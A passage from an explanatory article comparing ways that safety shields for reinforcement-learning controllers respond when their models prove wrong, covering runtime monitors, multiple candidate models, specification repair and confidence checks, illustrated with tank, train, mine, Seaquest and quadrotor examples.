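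The monitor still detects an error only after the step has happened. Suppose a 100-litre tank holds 99.6 litres and the controller decides once a second. Under the model, an inflow of 0.4 litres per second is safe. If a faulty valve lets in 0.6 litres instead, the level reaches 100.2 litres, and the monitor detects the fault just as the tank overflows.

Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks each action in advance against a model with a bounded error. If the designer can guarantee that the real flow exceeds the chosen one by at most 0.3 litres per second, this monitor blocks any inflow above 0.1 litres per second. The faulty valve, which adds 0.2, then brings the level to only 99.9 litres. After the alarm, the controller can drain the tank at 1 litre per second, which still lowers the level despite an error of 0.3. Mitsch and Platzer point out that without some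 bound on the error, no guarantee is possible and the fallback is only a best effort.

The fallback also has to work when the model is wrong. In the example of the train with overestimated brakes, a monitor cannot detect the error until the train brakes. After one second of braking, the monitor detects it because the speed is 19 m/s instead of the predicted 18.8. But the train is already braking as hard as it can and still overruns, which only a larger margin beforehand would have prevented.

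### Keeping several candidate models

An alarm shows that a model is wrong without showing which model is right. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, prepare for this by starting with several candidate models. Each has its own safety proof and two monitors from ModelPlex: a model monitor and a controller monitor, which checks actions before the agent takes them. Their algorithm, µlearning, repeats three steps:

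1. Drop every candidate whose model monitor rejects the last step.
2. List the actions that the controller monitors of all remaining candidates allow.
3. Let the learning algorithm choose an action from the list, then observe the new state and the reward.

Fulton and Platzer prove that if one of the original candidates is accurate, the agent never reaches an unsafe state, even if it doesn't know which candidate that is. The accurate candidate is consistent with every step, so the algorithm never drops it. Every action the agent takes is therefore safe under that candidate, so its safety proof applies to the whole run.

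The theorem also requires that the remaining candidates always have at least one allowed action in common. This can fail if the danger is in different places in different candidates. For example, if a trap is on the left of a fork in one candidate and on the right in another, neither turn is safe under both.

Designers can produce the candidate models by modifying an existing one. Fulton and Platzer provide a library of modifications that change the equations, the controller and the proof together. For example, one adds a disturbance to the equations, and another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle. A third learns linear equations from recorded runs, without an initial model.

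Adding candidates makes it more likely that one is accurate, but it also makes the shield stricter until the agent has ruled some out. An active version of µlearning therefore prioritizes safe actions that will eliminate a candidate. Suppose that in every state, for each wrong candidate, there is an action that is safe under all candidates and would show that candidate to be wrong. If the agent keeps trying such actions with some fixed probability, the probability that any wrong candidate remains tends to zero.

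Eliminating a candidate model whenever possible isn't always enough to identify the correct one. In Fulton and Platzer's counterexample, an agent can set x only once, to 0 or 1, and then watches how x changes. The candidates are that x stays constant, that it grows at a rate of 5, and that it grows at a rate equal to x. If x really stays constant, starting at 1 rules out both wrong candidates. Starting at 0 rules out only growth at a rate of 5, because growth at a rate equal to x also predicts that x stays at 0, and the agent can't set x again to test it.

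### The cruise-control experiment

Fulton and Platzer tested µlearning on a simulated car that has to follow another car without hitting it. An unknown factor multiplied the relative acceleration of the two cars. The simulator chose the factor at random for each episode and kept it constant throughout. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of at most 100 steps.

The comparison method was justified speculative control, which Fulton and Platzer had introduced a year earlier. It uses a single verified model. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that this method can prove safety for systems with continuous motion, whereas most related methods cover only environments with discrete time steps. When the environment doesn't match the model, the method can still use the model's constraints to guide the agent, but it no longer gives a formal guarantee.

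µlearning avoided 204 more crashes than justified speculative control during training and earned a much higher total reward. The µlearning agent never crashed, so the other agent must have crashed 204 times, or about once every five episodes. The result confirms the theorem under the theorem's own condition, since an accurate model was among the candidates. It does not test what happens when that condition fails.

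In a second simulation, a car crossed an intersection and then had to avoid a pedestrian who might step into a crosswalk. The algorithm restored the full set of candidate models when the car moved on to the second task, because a model it had dropped at the intersection might be needed at the crosswalk.

### A train with three possible braking rates

The following example, which is not from the paper, shows how the candidates affect the shield. A train travels at 20 m/s and can accelerate at 1 m/s², and its controller chooses an action once a second. The candidates give the train's braking rate as 0.5, 0.8 or 1.0 m/s², and the true rate is 0.8. We assume for now that the sensors are perfect.

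At first, the train may accelerate only if doing so is safe at all three braking rates. The lowest rate is the strictest, so the train must be at least 461.5 m from the end of the cleared track to accelerate. All three candidates predict the same motion when the train accelerates or coasts, so the shield can't rule any of them out and stays this strict at least until the train brakes.

The candidates predict speeds of 19.5, 19.2 and 19.0 m/s after one second of braking. The train slows to 19.2 m/s, so the algorithm drops the other two candidates. At this speed, the train needs about 275 m before it may accelerate, compared with 428 m if the lowest braking rate were still a candidate. Braking is safe under every candidate, so the active version would test the brakes early.

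### When every candidate is wrong

Now suppose the true rate is 0.4 m/s². After one second of braking, the speed is 19.6 m/s, which rules out all three candidates. Fulton and Platzer's published algorithm has no rule for this case. It lists the actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and when there are no candidates, every action trivially qualifies. The shield would then allow the train to accelerate, just as the water tank's shield allowed every action after an impossible reading. A designer has to add a rule, such as full braking whenever no candidates remain.

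That rule helps only if the train first brakes early enough. The train needs about 500 m to stop, so it has room if it tests its brakes 1,000 m from the end of the track. If it first brakes 400 m from the end, the last point that the 0.5 candidate allows, it overruns by about 100 m whatever the shield does next.

The set can also become empty when there is no danger. A true rate of 0.75 contradicts all three candidates, although a shield that relied on 0.5 would have been safe. Candidates that cover ranges, such as 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 0.9, avoid this.

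Candidates that are wrong but not yet contradicted are more dangerous. Suppose the brakes deliver 0.8 m/s² on dry track but only 0.4 on a wet stretch near the end. A test on dry track leaves only the 0.8 candidate, and the shield lets the train accelerate until it is 296 m from the end. On the wet stretch the train would need about 572 m to stop, so it overruns by about 276 m. If all three candidates had remained, the shield would have required 461.5 m and the overrun would have been 110 m, so ruling out candidates made the accident worse. Adding a candidate of 0.4 at the start would not have helped, because the dry test would have eliminated it too. The theorem requires a candidate that is accurate for the whole run, which here means one that includes both kinds of track.

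### Rewriting a broken assumption

A program can repair the model after something contradicts it, instead of preparing alternatives beforehand. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) does this for specifications in GR(1), a part of temporal logic for which programs can compute controllers efficiently. A GR(1) specification states what the system must guarantee if the environment meets certain assumptions.

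In one test, an agent controls a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high and must stay off after methane appears because of the explosion risk. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules conflict and the original shield has no correct action.

When a checker detects a broken assumption, it pauses the agent and starts a repair. A program that learns logical rules from examples first weakens the assumptions until they permit the observed run. A second program checks whether the system can still meet all its guarantees. If not, it produces a strategy by which the environment could force a violation, and the first program uses that strategy to weaken the guarantees. In the mine, the repair removes the assumption and requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. This choice reflects a judgement that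 pumping in methane is the greater danger.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the new specification is achievable, permits everything the old assumptions permitted, and leaves the agent with an allowed action in its current state. The proof concerns the weakened guarantees, so a repaired agent can be "correct" even if it no longer does something the designers originally required.

The second test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. In the model, each step under water used one of 64 units of oxygen. In the test environment, consumption doubled once the oxygen fell to 48 units. In a published example, the repair removed the assumption that this could not happen, then dropped the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest levels, but kept the rule that the oxygen must never run out.

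The table shows results after the assumption broke. Success in the mine means satisfying the repaired rules throughout an episode, and success in Seaquest means never running out of oxygen.

| Agent | Mine: success | Mine: reward | Seaquest: success | Seaquest: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0% | −672 | 0% | 0 |
| Shield from the original specification | 0% | −747 | 0% | 0 |
| Shield with automatic repair | 100% | −765 | 100% | 59 |
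| Shield repaired in advance | not tested | not tested | 100% | 76 |
| Fixed controller from the repaired specification | 100% | −1,018 | not tested | not tested |
| Two learners with safety constraints, no shield | 1% each | −780 and −691 | 100% each | 20 and 22 |

With the repaired shield, the agent earned most of the reward it could have earned if the designers had known about the change. The original shield's score of 0% in the mine is harsh, given that the agent spent 99% of its time in states where the rules did not conflict, but one wrong action in methane can cause an explosion.

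The timing of the increase in oxygen consumption made the Seaquest test easier. A submarine that dives from the surface with a full tank can be at most 64 units deep when the oxygen reaches 48. It rises 4 units per step, so it can surface in 16 steps and use 32 units of oxygen, even at the doubled rate. If consumption had doubled when the submarine was at the bottom, at a depth of 92, it would have needed 46 units to surface with only about 41 left, and no repair could have saved it. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees may already have failed by the time the checker detects a violation.

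The repair also takes time, and they say its speed could be a bottleneck for large specifications. A game can be paused during the repair, but water keeps flowing into a real mine, so the agent needs a safe action to take in the meantime.

Some assumptions can never trigger a repair because no finite run can contradict them. For example, to guarantee that high water always clears eventually, the designers had to assume that methane will always eventually disappear for at least two steps. However long the methane lasts, it might still clear later, so the checker can only issue a warning after a long wait.

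### Retreating when confidence falls

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, present a method that responds to growing doubt about the model, even without an outright contradiction. They tested it on real quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors.

The starting model contains the basic equations of flight and a bound on the unknown disturbance at each state. A program solves a game between the controller and the worst disturbance within that bound to compute V(x), the clearance from the floor or ceiling that the controller can guarantee to maintain from state x. The learning algorithm may take any action while V is positive, and the safe controller takes over when V reaches zero.

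As data come in, a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes nearby states have similar disturbances, estimates the disturbance at each state, including states the quadrotor has not visited. The program recomputes the bounds from these estimates so that each contains the true disturbance with a chosen probability p, which was 95% in the experiments. Between updates, new readings change the probability that the true disturbance at the current state lies within the old bound. If this probability falls below a threshold λ₀, the safe controller takes over even when V is positive.

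Suppose the bound is ±2 m/s² with 95% confidence, and new readings move the estimated disturbance from 0 to 1.8 m/s² without changing its uncertainty. The estimate is still within the bound, but the probability that the true disturbance is within it drops to about 58%. If the threshold is 70%, the quadrotor retreats.

Retreating early is useful because the model doesn't have to be right everywhere. States with the same clearance V form a contour, and the quadrotor has to cross every contour between its current V and zero before it can crash. Fisac and colleagues prove that the safe controller can prevent a crash if the disturbance bound is correct along one of these contours. Checking whole contours takes too much computation for most robots, so the experiments checked only the current state. That test gives only a probability that V will not shrink at that moment and doesn't guarantee safety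 for the whole flight.

In the first experiment, the learning controller began with all its weights at zero and let the quadrotor fall. The safe controller caught it above the floor, and within about 60 seconds the quadrotor was roughly following its planned path, without ever crashing. The second experiment tested updates to the model. After 10 seconds of flight, the program took about 2 seconds to compute a new safe region, but this region was too large. The readings soon came close to the new bounds, and the quadrotor would not descend. A further update with 20 seconds of data corrected the region, and the low-confidence interventions stopped.

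In the third, Fisac and colleagues switched on a fan near the floor after about 45 seconds, a disturbance missing from the model. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the confidence check, but with the check it moved away from the airflow and never touched the ground. The published comparison covers only one flight with the check and one without, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it would fail.

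### What each response still guarantees

The responses differ most in the time between the start of an error and its detection.

| Response | Main assumption | When it reacts | Guarantee before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model monitor and fallback | The error has a known bound | After the first step that the model cannot explain | Safety if a prediction monitor allows for the error, otherwise none |
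| Several candidates | One candidate is accurate for the whole run | After a step that contradicts a candidate | Full safety |
| Specification repair | The states are discrete, and the agent can wait safely | After the first broken assumption | None |
| Confidence check at the current state | Nearby states have similar disturbances | When confidence falls below a threshold, possibly before any contradiction | A probability that the clearance will not shrink at that moment |

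Only the candidate method keeps its full guarantee without detecting an error, because it never relies on the wrong candidates alone. In effect, its designers included the error in the starting model. Specification repair can handle an event that nobody listed in advance, but only if the agent survives it first.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* criticizes both methods that use numerical models, arguing that a finite list of candidates can express only limited kinds of uncertainty and that Gaussian-process methods lack rigorous guarantees under assumptions a designer can easily check. The fan is an example of the second problem, since switching it on changed the disturbance at places the quadrotor had already measured.

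### False alarms and delay

With real sensors, a single contradiction is weak evidence that the model is wrong. The tank's monitor requires the level to equal x + f · t exactly, and even a correct model would fail this test at almost every reading. Mitsch and Platzer warn that monitors for such exact models switch to the fallback too often. They recommend adding sensor error and normal disturbances to the model and proving safety for the result. Loosening only the monitor would be unsafe because the monitor would then accept steps that the proof does not cover.

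The harm a false alarm does depends on the response. A needless fallback wastes time, and the quadrotor's learning algorithm regains control once confidence recovers. In µlearning, one bad reading can permanently eliminate the accurate candidate, after which the theorem no longer applies. In specification repair, a false alarm can remove a correct assumption and needlessly weaken a guarantee.

In the train example, a wider tolerance reduces false alarms but delays the detection of a wrong model. Suppose the model gives a braking rate of 1.0 m/s², and a sensor measures the rate once a second with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². If the monitor rejects the model whenever a reading differs from the model's rate by more than 0.2 m/s², it has a 99% chance of rejecting a correct model within 100 readings. With a tolerance of 0.4 m/s², this chance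 falls to about 0.6%.

But the wider tolerance makes real errors harder to detect. If the true rate is 0.8, the monitor with a tolerance of 0.2 needs two readings on average, and the one with a tolerance of 0.4 needs 44. The train takes 25 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so the second monitor is more likely than not to miss the error during the stop.

Averaging 16 readings reduces the standard deviation to 0.025. With a tolerance of 0.1, false alarms are then rare and the error is almost certain to be detected, but only after 16 seconds, when the train has covered 218 m of its 250 m stopping distance. The train can test its brakes far from the end of the track, where this delay is safe. A quadrotor that flies into an unexpected airflow near the floor cannot test for it at a safe height, so its designer has to accept more false alarms or keep it farther from the floor.
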